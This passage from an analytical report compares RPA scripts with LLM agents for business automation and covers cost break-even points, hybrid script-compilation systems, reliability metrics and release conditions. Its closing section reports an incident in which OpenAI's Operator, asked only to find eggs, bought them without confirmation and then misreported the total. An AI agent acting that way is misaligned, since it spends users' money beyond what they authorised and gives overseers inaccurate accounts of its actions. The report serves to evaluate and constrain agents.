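Schulz and colleagues also give the agent a "complete download rate" of 100 per cent, defined as the share of registered patients for whom it collected every expected report. This is hard to reconcile with the five reports the agent missed in the first round, since at least one patient's set must have been incomplete that week. The figure could be right if a patient counted as complete when either round succeeded, but that isn't part of the definition. Schulz and colleagues rely on this rate to conclude that script and agent were equally reliable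 at carrying out the process, but the count of missed reports is better evidence.

The script's errors were also easier to trace and fix than the agent's. Using the script's logs, the developers found that all five wrong downloads happened because it had read the wrong frame of the web page or one that was still loading. They corrected the code, and the fault didn't return in later tests. The agent found only 93 per cent of the reports in the first round and all of them in the second, with the same patients and instructions. Nobody has explained the improvement, so it offers whoever is accountable for the process little more reassurance than an unexplained decline would.

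### What the comparisons can support

Both studies are small. One developer built each UiPath script once, and ten runs are too few to distinguish an agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 80 per cent. The medical study covers 456 decisions per automation, but they come from one website and include every patient twice.

The agents' models are also weak by current standards. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite was a budget model even when new. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes on both tasks, so the error rates are a poor guide to how an agent would perform today.

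Neither study did much to test how scripts cope with screen changes, which is where agents are usually said to have the advantage. The laboratory's portal kept the same layout throughout, so that study doesn't show how much work it takes to repair a script after a layout change, despite the word "Maintenance" in its title. The only layout that changed was the web form with shuffled fields, and the UiPath script completed it ten times out of ten because a script that finds a field by its label works wherever the field is. A fair test of adaptability would rename the fields, add a new mandatory one or move the form to another page, then count both the failures and the hours spent on repairs.

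The medical agent also had little freedom. Ordinary program code filtered the reports by date and keyword, saved the files and removed duplicates, while the model mainly navigated the site. This design is sensible, but it means the study compares a script with something close to a fixed workflow in which a model carries out some of the steps.

*GPA* (Zhao, Liew and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Salesforce, compares a system that replays a recorded demonstration with an agent running a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. The agent received a written description of the same demonstration. On 16 office tasks, such as submitting an expense claim or filling in a form in the business software SAP, the replay succeeded every time and took an average of 34 seconds. The agent succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts and took an average of 329 seconds. Its success rate was 93 per cent on short tasks, which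 averaged 11 steps, and 88 per cent on longer ones, which averaged 27.

The tasks differ too much between the studies to measure progress from one to the other. Even with a better model, the agent is still slower than the script because it waits for a large model at every step. An agent that sends commands instead of clicking would narrow the gap.

### When a script pays for itself

A script costs more to build and less to run, so it becomes the better choice after a certain number of runs:

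*n = D / (cₐ − cₛ)*

Here *D* is the extra time or money needed to build the script, and *cₐ* and *cₛ* are the time or money needed for one run by the agent and by the script. In the invoice task of Průcha and colleagues, instructing the agent instead of writing the script saved 225 minutes, or 13,500 seconds, but each run took the agent about 183 seconds longer. The agent's slower runs use up the saving after 13,500 / 183, or about 74 runs. With four invoices per run, the invoice company would reach 74 runs in a day.

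About two of the four hours spent on the script went to learning the OCR software and undoing a formatting mistake. A developer who had done such work before might have saved those two hours, which would lower the break-even point to about 34 runs.

This calculation treats a minute of computer time as equal to a minute of a developer's time, although a developer's minute costs far more. At this speed, the agent would need about 141 hours a month for 10,000 invoices and the script about 14, and one computer running at night can handle either workload. Slowness matters when somebody is waiting for the answer or a payment run closes at a fixed hour, but even then the company can often add a second machine.

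It makes more sense to compare costs in money. One run of the invoice task cost about $0.28 in model fees. If a developer costs $60 an hour (an invented figure), the 225 minutes cost $225, which the agent's fees would match after about 800 runs, or 3,200 invoices. The invoice company handles that many in only ten days. A department with 40 such invoices a month would need more than six years, so the script might never be worth writing there.

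Failed agent runs lower the break-even point. If a clerk needs five minutes to sort out each failure, at $3 a time, and the agent fails in four runs out of ten, failures add $1.20 to the average run. That is over four times the model fee, and it brings the break-even down to about 150 runs. Each hour that a developer spends repairing the script after a screen has changed raises the break-even by 40 runs.

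### Scripts that took a year

Four hours is also unusually short for getting a script into service. In a company, the developer has to find out how the process really works, get access to several systems and obtain the security department's approval. For *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024) interviewed managers at two organisations that had been through this before agents were a practical alternative.

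One large company automated a single invoice process. It paid an RPA vendor $150,000 and outside consultants $100,000, and three full-time employees helped connect the robot to existing systems. The robot began regular work more than twelve months after the contract. At first it was right only 60 per cent of the time, and it took another six months to reach 95 per cent. Because a wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, two full-time employees watched the robot, and an outside firm checked its work in batches.

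Even so, five people with the robot could do what had taken 20. The project paid for itself quickly on almost any assumption about salaries. But the company refused to automate anything else this way because the work had been so painful, and it thought RPA could handle only about half the processes it had in mind.

The other organisation, a hospital, gained less from its robot, which after about 18 months saved roughly a fifth of one person's time. The robot covered two narrow tasks for one insurer and one department, and quarterly updates to the patient record system and changes to insurers' websites kept breaking it. Wornow and colleagues picked these cases to introduce their own alternative, so the cases may be worse than average.

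If a script cost the invoice company $250,000, an agent at $0.28 per four invoices would remain cheaper for almost 30 years. That exaggerates the agent's advantage, because much of the money went on working out the rules and connecting systems, which an agent also needs. But it shows that the break-even point depends mostly on how much human work a script requires. If a model can do most of that work, a script becomes worthwhile for far smaller tasks.

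### From an agent's run to a script

The combined method has five steps. *AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) carries out all five, and other systems from the same year handle some of them differently.

**1. Work out the procedure.** An AutoRPA agent performs a sample task on the screen and may retry twice if it fails. The program stores every screenshot and action. In tests with GPT-4.1 on phone apps, the complete method succeeded in 51.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 32.5 per cent when the model had to write the script without trying the task first.

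**2. Generate the code.** The agent's record contains actions such as "click element 2", which are useless once the screen changes. A second model call turns each one into an instruction that finds the element by its description. For the invoice company, it might produce this:

```
field = find_element(text="Total amount", editable=True)
assert field != -1, "Cannot find the total field"
input_text(field, invoice_total)
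```

The middle line stops the script if the field is missing. Without this translation step, the success rate fell to 40.2 per cent. Another model call then assembles the instructions into one function with conditions and loops, and replaces details such as the invoice number with variables.

**3. Test it.** AutoRPA runs the function on the sample tasks it has seen so far. When the function fails on one, the agent takes over at that point and finishes the task, and the model uses a record of the agent's steps to revise the code. The model has three attempts to produce a function that passes every sample. If it can't, the agent continues to do that type of task itself.

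**4. The script handles routine cases.** For each new case, a model reads the request and fills in the variables, and the script carries out the remaining steps.

**5. Return failures to the agent.** If the script stops, the agent continues from there or starts again.

The systems differ most in how much they require of a script before it does real work. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to writing 20 to 50 lines of business rules inside templates that people have already tested. The code must then pass four checks: a scan for security faults, a syntax check, an isolated run on test data, and a comparison of its results with known correct answers. On 400 tasks, all the code passed the first three checks, but 16 pieces gave wrong answers, which only the fourth check caught. The security check caught only 15 of 20 deliberately unsafe samples.

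In Chundru's *Agentic Compilation* (2026), a model reads a shortened version of a web page and writes a plan as a structured list of steps. A person approves or corrects the plan before a simple program carries it out.

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that handles faults in cloud networks and turns procedures into scripts based on their record in real work. An agent carries out each procedure at first, and a person must approve any change to the network. After at least ten successful runs, with no safety violations and the same sequence of actions in at least 90 per cent of them, the procedure can become a fixed workflow that still uses a model for some steps. It must also pass tests that the system generates from those runs. Removing the model entirely requires at least 50 more successful runs, 99 per cent consistency in the model's classifications,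 a set of tests passed without the model, and a person's review of the final rules.

Malik's system can also return a scripted procedure to the model. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a script could no longer read it. The system restored the model step, which could read the new format, and turned the procedure back into a script after a series of clean runs. Chundru's design includes a similar repair by a model, but the published tests don't measure it.

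### What each method fixes and what it costs

GPA, the Salesforce system, starts from a person's demonstration instead of an agent's run. Its difficulty is finding the right button again when the window has a different size. For each item near the button, the recording stores the distance *r* between the two. If the button is now at position *x* and the window has stretched by a factor *s*, the neighbour should be at

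*x + s × r*

with a separate calculation for the vertical direction. If a label was 120 pixels to the right of the button and the window is now one and a half times as wide, the label should be 180 pixels to the right. GPA tries many values of *x* and *s* and keeps those that put the neighbours where the screen shows them. It clicks only if the match is good and the best guesses agree. Otherwise it waits a second and looks again, and after several attempts it stops with an error.

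| Method | What is fixed | What still calls a model | Measured success | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled AI | The order of steps and the business rules | Nothing in structured tasks; set reading steps for documents | Correct code for 96% of 400 tasks | 9,600 tokens once, against 552 per case for a model |
| Agentic Compilation | A plan for one website | Nothing while the plan runs | 80 to 94% of plans usable, and 95 to 98% of their runs correct | $0.002 to $0.092 per plan |
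| Progressive Crystallization | Everything in 45% of runs, the order of steps in another 30% | Classification in the 30%, most steps in the other 25% | Over 90% of common incident types resolved without a person | Over 70% less per incident after eight months |
| AutoRPA | Steps, conditions and loops for one type of task | Filling in variables, reading difficult screens, and the agent after a failure | 75.9% of phone tasks; 70.7% without the agent | 30,600 tokens per task; 6,200 without the agent |
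| GPA | The recorded steps | Small models on the user's own computer, to find elements | All 16 office tasks | 34 seconds per run |

The break-even formula also works for tokens, the words or parts of words by which providers charge for model use. Compiled AI uses 9,600 tokens to write the code and saves 552 per case, so it breaks even after about 17 cases.

The success rates in the table measure different things, so they can't be used as a ranking. Agentic Compilation can fail at two stages. For web forms, 80 per cent of the plans were usable and 95 per cent of their runs were correct, or about 76 per cent overall, based on only ten plans. Chundru expects human corrections to bring reliability close to 100 per cent. Nobody ran the agent used for the cost comparison, and its $150 cost for 500 web pages is an estimate from assumed page sizes and prices.

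AutoRPA provides the cleanest evidence because it compares the agent, the script and the combination on the same 116 types of phone task. With GPT-5, the agent alone succeeded in 74.1 per cent of tasks and used 142,500 tokens per task. The script alone had a success rate only 3.4 percentage points lower and used 96 per cent fewer tokens. The evidence for this saving is solid. The combination succeeded in two more tasks than the agent alone, but that may be luck, since each type of task was tested only once. The combination's agent could also retry during the building stage, which the agent alone could not do.

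Malik's figures come from real operations handling tens of thousands of incidents a month, but there was no control group, and other changes over the eight months could also have lowered the cost. The shift to scripts alone could account for the saving. An agent's run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, and a run with a few model steps uses 1,000 to 5,000. At the midpoints of these ranges, the mix after eight months averages 8,400 tokens per incident, 72 per cent less than if the agent handled every incident.

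### What is lost when judgement is frozen

A script can only repeat decisions that a person or model has already made, which severely limits its ability to read documents. Trooskens and colleagues tested five ways of extracting data from 5,680 invoices with poor scans and hundreds of layouts. Fixed text patterns found 20.3 per cent of the key fields, such as the invoice number and the total. A language model found 80.0 per cent, as did a script that called the model only for reading. The same model found 80.0 and 77.8 per cent inside two agent frameworks. The fixed patterns did worst on customer names (10.1 per cent) and amounts of money (9.2 per cent), which can appear almost anywhere on a page.

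Scripting the order of the steps therefore did not lower accuracy, but scripting how the invoices were read lowered it by 60 percentage points. The script with model calls did better than the model alone on invoice lines, at 80.4 per cent against 74.5. None of these results is good enough for paying suppliers without further checks, since one key field in five was still wrong or missing.

Replaying a recording also loses small acts of judgement. GPA can't choose a new date in a pop-up calendar, because the number of clicks depends on which month is showing. A recording that picked 14 May will work only for that date.

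A script that carries on when it should stop is more dangerous than a visible failure like the stuck calendar, because a case returns to the agent only if something signals a failure. Suppose the invoice company's agent has handled 50 partial deliveries, and in each one the missing goods arrived later. A script built from these runs will record what arrived, pay for it and leave the order open. Then a supplier writes that the remaining chairs in an order are out of production. An agent would read this and close the order. The script completes every step without an error and leaves the order open, so the company keeps waiting for chairs that will not arrive.

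More examples help, but even a long trial can miss rare cases. A situation that occurs in one case out of 200 has a 78 per cent chance of never appearing in 50 runs. If the same rate holds across all the company's invoices, the situation will occur 50 times a month. AutoRPA builds its scripts from three examples and removes steps that seem redundant. A search for duplicate invoices might seem redundant if none of the three examples included a duplicate.

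Malik argues that each move towards a script leaves a procedure at least as safe, because the result is easier to reproduce, inspect and test. This holds for errors someone is looking for, such as the frame fault repaired in the medical study. But if nobody notices that a script lacks the duplicate check, it will let through every double payment, whereas an agent that skips the check in one run out of 20 will let through only some.

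The company can reduce this risk by writing down when a script applies as well as what it does. The part-delivery script could run only if the order, the receipt and the invoice agree on the quantity delivered and a model finds nothing in the email except a promise to send the rest. The model would only check the email, and the script would do the bookkeeping. All other cases would go to the agent.

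### The least autonomy that does the job

Ali and colleagues, who advise buyers to aim for the minimum autonomy that works reliably, also propose a calculation that helps to explain why. The net value of automating a process is

*V = T + E + R − C − O − L*

where *T* is the value of the working time saved, *E* the cost of the errors avoided and *R* any extra revenue. Against these stand *C*, the cost of computing and tools, *O*, the cost of oversight, and *L*, the expected loss from wrong changes to the company's records. In financial services, they write, the last two often dominate.

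About 8,500 of the invoice company's 10,000 monthly invoices pass every rule in the script. At seven cents an invoice, the price in the test by Průcha and colleagues, the agent would cost $700 a month if it processed all 10,000 and $105 if it processed only the 1,500 exceptions. That $595 difference is small compared with what mistakes could cost. If the agent mishandled just 1 per cent of the 8,500 invoices that the script would have processed correctly, and each mistake cost $400, the company would lose $34,000 a month and would also have to pay people to look for the mistakes.

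Giving a model less autonomy can also make it succeed more often. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary program control the sequence of steps and call the model only where a task needs reasoning or text. On OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, this design with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 86.8 per cent of tasks with a limit of 15 steps. In the public results, the same model running as an ordinary agent succeeded in 72.1 per cent with a limit of 100 steps. These figures come from separate tests, so the program may not account for the whole difference. Qi and colleagues accept that letting the model control the steps may work better when a task has no known structure, as in open-ended research.

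For each type of case, the company can start with a script and check what it gets wrong. If the script has trouble reading the input, adding a model step may be enough. If the right next step depends on what the previous one found, as when someone may or may not have agreed to a delivery charge, the case needs an agent. Two exceptions on the same list can need different approaches, and the right approach can change once the agent has solved the same problem often enough for a developer to turn the solution into a script.

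In LeMagIT's *RPA ou agent IA ?*, the head of the RPA and AI competence centre at Enedis, which operates most of France's electricity distribution network, argues that most processes need a reliable, cheap and auditable sequence of steps rather than a system that decides its next action on its own.

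## Measuring whether an agent handles every case the same way

Unlike a script, an agent may handle two identical invoices differently. Companies usually judge agents by their average success rate, which doesn't show whether the failures all come from one kind of case or could happen in any kind.

Suppose an agent handles 95 per cent of a company's 10,000 monthly invoices correctly. If all 500 failures are invoices in foreign currencies, the company can send foreign-currency invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. If the failures are scattered at random, someone has to check all 10,000 invoices to find them.

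Two test runs can also have the same average and still differ on many individual cases. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two runs, under nominally identical conditions, in which GPT-5.4 decided which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, the model kept 261 in one run and 262 in the other, but its decisions differed on 29 of the 316. Across all 1,131 records, its decisions differed on 94, or 8.3 per cent.

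### Three agents with the same average

Running each task several times shows how much an agent's results vary. Let *p* be the agent's chance of success on one task. If the runs are independent, the chance that *k* runs all succeed is *pᵏ*. The average of this chance over all tasks is called pass^k. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on every task will succeed in all five of its runs on a task only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Yao and colleagues used pass^k in 2024 for τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which an agent talks to users and changes records in a database.

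Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a related measure called outcome consistency:

*outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²*

Here *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task solved 80 per cent of the time scores 0.36, and one solved 90 per cent scores 0.64. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)².

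The table compares three invented agents that all succeed 90 per cent of the time on average.

| Success on individual tasks | All five runs succeed | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 59% | 0.64 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 66% | 0.68 |
| 100% on nine tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 1.00 |

The last agent is the easiest to use, provided the company can recognise the tasks the agent always fails. But if the company runs each test task only once, all three agents will look the same.

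Testing an agent five times on the same invoice is useful even though the company normally handles each invoice once, because many suppliers send almost the same invoice every month. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of handling each invoice correctly has only a 28 per cent chance of getting all 12 right in a year.

Running each task five times also makes an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. A task that the agent solves half the time should score 0, but five runs can't divide evenly into successes and failures, and the expected score is 0.2. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, describes a larger error in the original formula, which gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. Outcome consistency figures from before the correction therefore aren't comparable with the current ones.

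### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to measure more than just average performance.

Consistency covers the agent's steps and its use of resources as well as its results. For example, an agent might check the order, the receipt and the bank account before scheduling a payment in one run, but schedule the payment before checking the account in another. The two runs contain the same actions, so they match perfectly on the mix of actions, but they score only 0.5 on order because two of the four positions differ. This difference matters to an auditor because checking the account does little good after the money has been sent.

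**Robustness** is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The changes include tool failures, renamed data fields and reworded instructions. If an agent's success rate falls from 80 to 72 per cent when someone rewords its instructions, its robustness to rewording is 0.9.

**Predictability** concerns whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its results. One part of it is calibration, which sorts cases into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

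*calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|*

Here *n_b* is the number of cases in group *b*, *N* is the total number of cases, *y_b* is the share of the group's cases that the agent got right, and *c_b* is the agent's average confidence in that group. Suppose the agent states 95 per cent confidence for each of 60 invoices and gets 54 right (90 per cent). For another 40, it states 75 per cent confidence and gets 24 right (60 per cent). Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.91.

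A clerk can't rely on calibration alone to decide which cases to check. An agent that is right on 80 per cent of invoices and states 80 per cent confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clerk find the invoices it got wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agents in their study rated their confidence after finishing, so the results are more useful for choosing which completed cases to review than for predicting whether an agent would ask about a doubtful case before acting on it.

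**Safety** combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm it does when it breaks one:

*safety = 1 − (violation rate × average severity of the violations)*

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium-severity one as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 8 per cent of cases therefore scores 0.98, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 2 per cent. Over 10,000 invoices, the first agent would commit 800 low-severity violations and the second 200 high-severity ones, so the company should count high-severity violations separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the average of the other three dimensions, because averaging would hide rare but severe harm.

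### What the study found

The study covers 15 models that came out between early 2024 and mid-2026, counting GPT-5.2 twice because it ran with two different settings:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 (twice), o1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo
- **Google:** Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Haiku

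Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research, file handling and reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the provider's computers. They also tested five rewordings of each task, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a 20 per cent probability.

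They conclude that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, and overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the study measures consistency. An agent that never solves a task scores 1 for outcome consistency on that task. If it improves to solving the task 80 per cent of the time, it is much more useful, but its score falls to 0.36. The least accurate agent on the dashboard scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent with 50.3 per cent accuracy scores 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues reasonably wanted measures that don't depend on capability, but a company should always read the consistency score alongside the success rate.

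Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scores only 0.54 on discrimination, close to guessing. If the invoice company asked that agent which finished cases a clerk should check, its choices would be little better than a random sample.

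Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when a task was reworded. Scores for robustness to rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes. The company should therefore test even small edits to its agent's instructions.

Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong amount, such as an incorrect charge or refund, which is a bad sign for using agents to handle payments. But a language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. The τ-bench results also rest on so few tasks that each one accounts for almost four percentage points.

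Both sets of tasks had flaws that a company could easily repeat in its own tests. The original τ-bench counted some wrong answers as correct, which made some agents look overconfident when they were right. Nearly all agents scored better for predictability once the faulty tasks were removed. If the invoice company uses its clerks' past decisions as the correct answers, it should have someone check them first. With GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file that came with the task or on public websites, until Princeton blocked both for the final version. An agent that practises on last year's invoices could look up how the company booked them, so the test copy of the ledger mustn't contain those entries.

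### Newer models over repeated runs

In late November 2026, the dashboard still covered the same 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Other researchers have run repeated tests on newer models, but these mainly measure consistency, not the other three dimensions.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a project with Microsoft, tested 18 models on 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and office support, with 20 runs per task. A program checked the databases after each run and failed the agent for any missing, wrong or extra change. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) used eight runs per task. The table shows some of their results.

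| Test | Model | Average success | At least one run succeeds | All runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | Not given here | 47.5% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| Financial audit, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| Financial audit, 8 runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 64% | 18% |
| Financial audit, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% |

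Claude Opus 5 is more dependable than the drop from 66.5 to 47.5 per cent may suggest. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. But about 70 per cent of its successes came from tasks it solved every time. For Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, the figure was about 20 per cent. Qwen can solve most of the tasks in at least some attempts, but that is little help to a company that can't reverse a wrong payment and try again.

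The two GPT models in the audit test had the same average, but the newer one was less consistent. That result doesn't carry over to all kinds of work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so on only 9. Yet Opus succeeded at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A company therefore needs to measure consistency on its own cases.

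### Whether better models make these measures redundant

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy as long as models make mistakes. Two models with equal accuracy can differ in whether they fail on a fixed set of tasks, and an accurate model may still do badly when the wording changes. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would not need the separate measurement, because it would be perfectly consistent and could state full confidence every time without being wrong. But they point out that current models are far from this on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

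The objection has some merit for easier work. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which has 467 tasks that require a series of dependent calls to other software, the leading models' rates of success in all five runs were only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rates. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was 26.3 points. A very accurate agent also can't have a large gap. If it succeeds in 99 per cent of runs, it must succeed in all five runs on at least 95 per cent of tasks.

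Even so, 99 per cent accuracy leaves 100 wrong invoices a month. Better models make the consistency score less important, but the company still needs to look at confidence, to see whether it can predict which invoices will be wrong, and at severity, to see how much damage the errors do.

Rabanser and colleagues also discuss whether consistency is always desirable. A user who is brainstorming, for example, wants different ideas each time. An invoice agent should reach the same result every time, but it may not matter whether it looks up the receipt or the purchase order first, and a company can leave such differences out of its consistency score.

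### Ten records of the same kind

Repeating one invoice five times shows whether the agent's choices vary, but not whether it can handle a similar invoice from another supplier with different amounts. Bechard and colleagues measured how agents handle such variation with their ServiceNow tasks, which come in 33 types, with ten versions of each. All versions of a type involve the same operation, such as creating an incident report, but with different records and values. The table shows the results for agents that used the command line.

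| Model | Average success | Types in which all ten versions succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 77.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5% | 33.3% |

The averages are within six points of each other, but GPT-5.4 completed all ten versions for five times as many task types as Sonnet did. The kind of operation also made a large difference. Agents did best when they had to enter clearly specified data. They completed all ten versions in 69.4 per cent of the task types that involved ordering from a catalogue and 55.0 per cent of those that involved filling in a form. In categories that required reading or calculating a displayed value, they never completed all ten.

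These figures can't be compared directly with pass^k on τ-bench, which repeats the same task. Each of the ten versions ran only once, so a single failure could mean that the agent can't handle that record or that it failed by chance. To tell these apart, the invoice company could take ten part deliveries from different suppliers and run each five times. If one invoice fails in all five runs, the agent can't handle something about it, and a developer can look for the cause. If several invoices fail once or twice each, the problem is that the agent handles the same invoice differently from run to run. At seven cents an invoice, the 50 runs would cost $3.50.

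### Turning test results into conditions for release

A company has to decide in advance which results are good enough. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a standard document for this in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. The paper is a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, with co-authors from universities and industry. Hsu previously led the US regulator of national banks.

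A profile describes one agent in one company, because the same product can be harmless with read-only access and dangerous with permission to make payments. It makes a limited claim that tests can disprove, covering how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls surround it. For the invoice company, the claim might be that the agent reliably prepares part deliveries from domestic suppliers for payment, that it can't make payments, and that a clerk approves each payment. This claim doesn't cover credit notes or foreign suppliers, so the company would have to test those separately.

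The profile includes "floors", which are minimum results that the company sets before testing. If the agent misses one, the company can't issue the profile, however good the average is. Hsu and colleagues recommend the measures from Rabanser and colleagues but keep them separate and don't combine them into one score. They don't say what the minimum figures should be. The invoice company might choose these for part deliveries:

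| Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| 300 past part deliveries, one run each | No wrong payment proposed, and at least 285 prepared correctly; the agent passes the others to a clerk |
| 30 of these invoices, five runs each | The same result in all five runs for at least 28 |
| The same 30 with reworded emails | A different result for no more than one |
| Cases with at least 99 per cent stated confidence | No more than 1 in 100 wrong |
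| 50 emails that ask for payment to a new account | No attempt to pay, including attempts that another control blocks |

The company needs as many as 300 cases because a short series of successes proves little. An agent that proposed a wrong payment in 1 per cent of cases would still have about a 5 per cent chance of proposing none in 300. If the test invoices are a fair sample of those the agent will receive, 300 cases without an error therefore make an error rate above 1 per cent unlikely. Ten cases without an error only make a rate above 26 per cent unlikely. The company would need about 30,000 tests to show in the same way that wrong payments happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. For rare but very costly mistakes, blocking the action makes more sense than relying on testing.

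How strict the conditions should be depends on who sees the agent's work before it takes effect. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but isn't acceptable if it works alone.

Who did the testing also matters. The proposal has three levels of evidence. At the lowest, the company only describes the agent from its documents and settings. At the next, the company tests the agent, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. Even the lowest level can reveal problems, such as a login that lets the agent change data when the policy only allows it to read data.

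No company has yet shown that such profiles prevent incidents. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet known which measures predict real incidents, how often to repeat a test, or whether companies can produce profiles at a reasonable cost.

### When to test again

A passed test applies only to the agent as it was when tested. Each profile therefore has an expiry date and a list of changes that end it early. In both of the proposal's worked examples, the profile lasts one month. Changes that normally end it early include a new area of work, an action with more serious consequences, the removal of an important control, and a change to the model or its surrounding program that could affect the tested behaviour.

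Hsu and colleagues describe a bank's agent for payment exceptions that may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes but can't move money. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the agent's profile until it has repeated the tests, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day. Smaller changes may need only some of the tests, but the proposal leaves open how to choose them.

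The proposal's minimum description of an agent covers its model, program, tools, access rights and surroundings, but not its memory. That is a gap for agents that learn, so the company should also repeat the relevant tests when it approves a new version of the memory.

A company may not notice every change to a model that runs on the provider's computers. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that, in three runs, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 engineering problems that had no valid solution, but in a later run it rejected only 12. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such drop. It is unclear from the data whether the provider had changed Opus 5 or whether its results simply vary more than the first three runs suggested. Either way, the earlier results were a poor guide to the later one, which is a good reason to repeat tests on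 a schedule even when nobody has announced a change, and to sample live cases in between.

When the company compares a new model with the old one, it should look at individual invoices as well as the averages. It first needs to run the old model twice on the same invoices, because some decisions will differ even if nothing has changed. If the old model's two runs differ on 8 per cent of invoices, and the old and new models differ on 9 per cent, there is little sign of a general change. But if most of the new differences involve part deliveries, the company should keep those invoices with the old model or a clerk until someone has found out why.

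## Limiting what an agent is able to do

The invoice company could write in its agent's instructions, "Never pay a bank account that nobody has confirmed by telephone." This would make a wrong payment unlikely. The company could also set its payment program to refuse any account without a recorded confirmation, which would block the payment regardless of why the agent tried to make it.

In the notation of the section on how agents choose steps, an instruction is part of the history *hₜ* that the model receives, so it can only change the probability *π(aₜ | hₜ)* that the agent attempts the payment. Taking away the payment tool removes the action from the set *A*. A check in the payment program leaves the action available but changes its result, because the program now refuses the request and no money moves.

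If 200 invoices a month show an unconfirmed account, the company can expect two or three wrong payments a year even if the agent ignores the instruction in only one such case out of 1,000. That rate may be optimistic, since the agents that Banerjee and colleagues tested broke prohibitions far more often.

### An agent that bought eggs

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged in to his grocery delivery accounts so that Operator could search them, according to his article, which the NZ Herald reprinted. One site had eggs for $5.99 but a minimum order of $20. Operator moved on to Instacart, picked a dozen at $13.19 and bought them. Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card app alert. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists the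 bill as $31.43 with delivery, tip and fees, but Operator reported $19.68.

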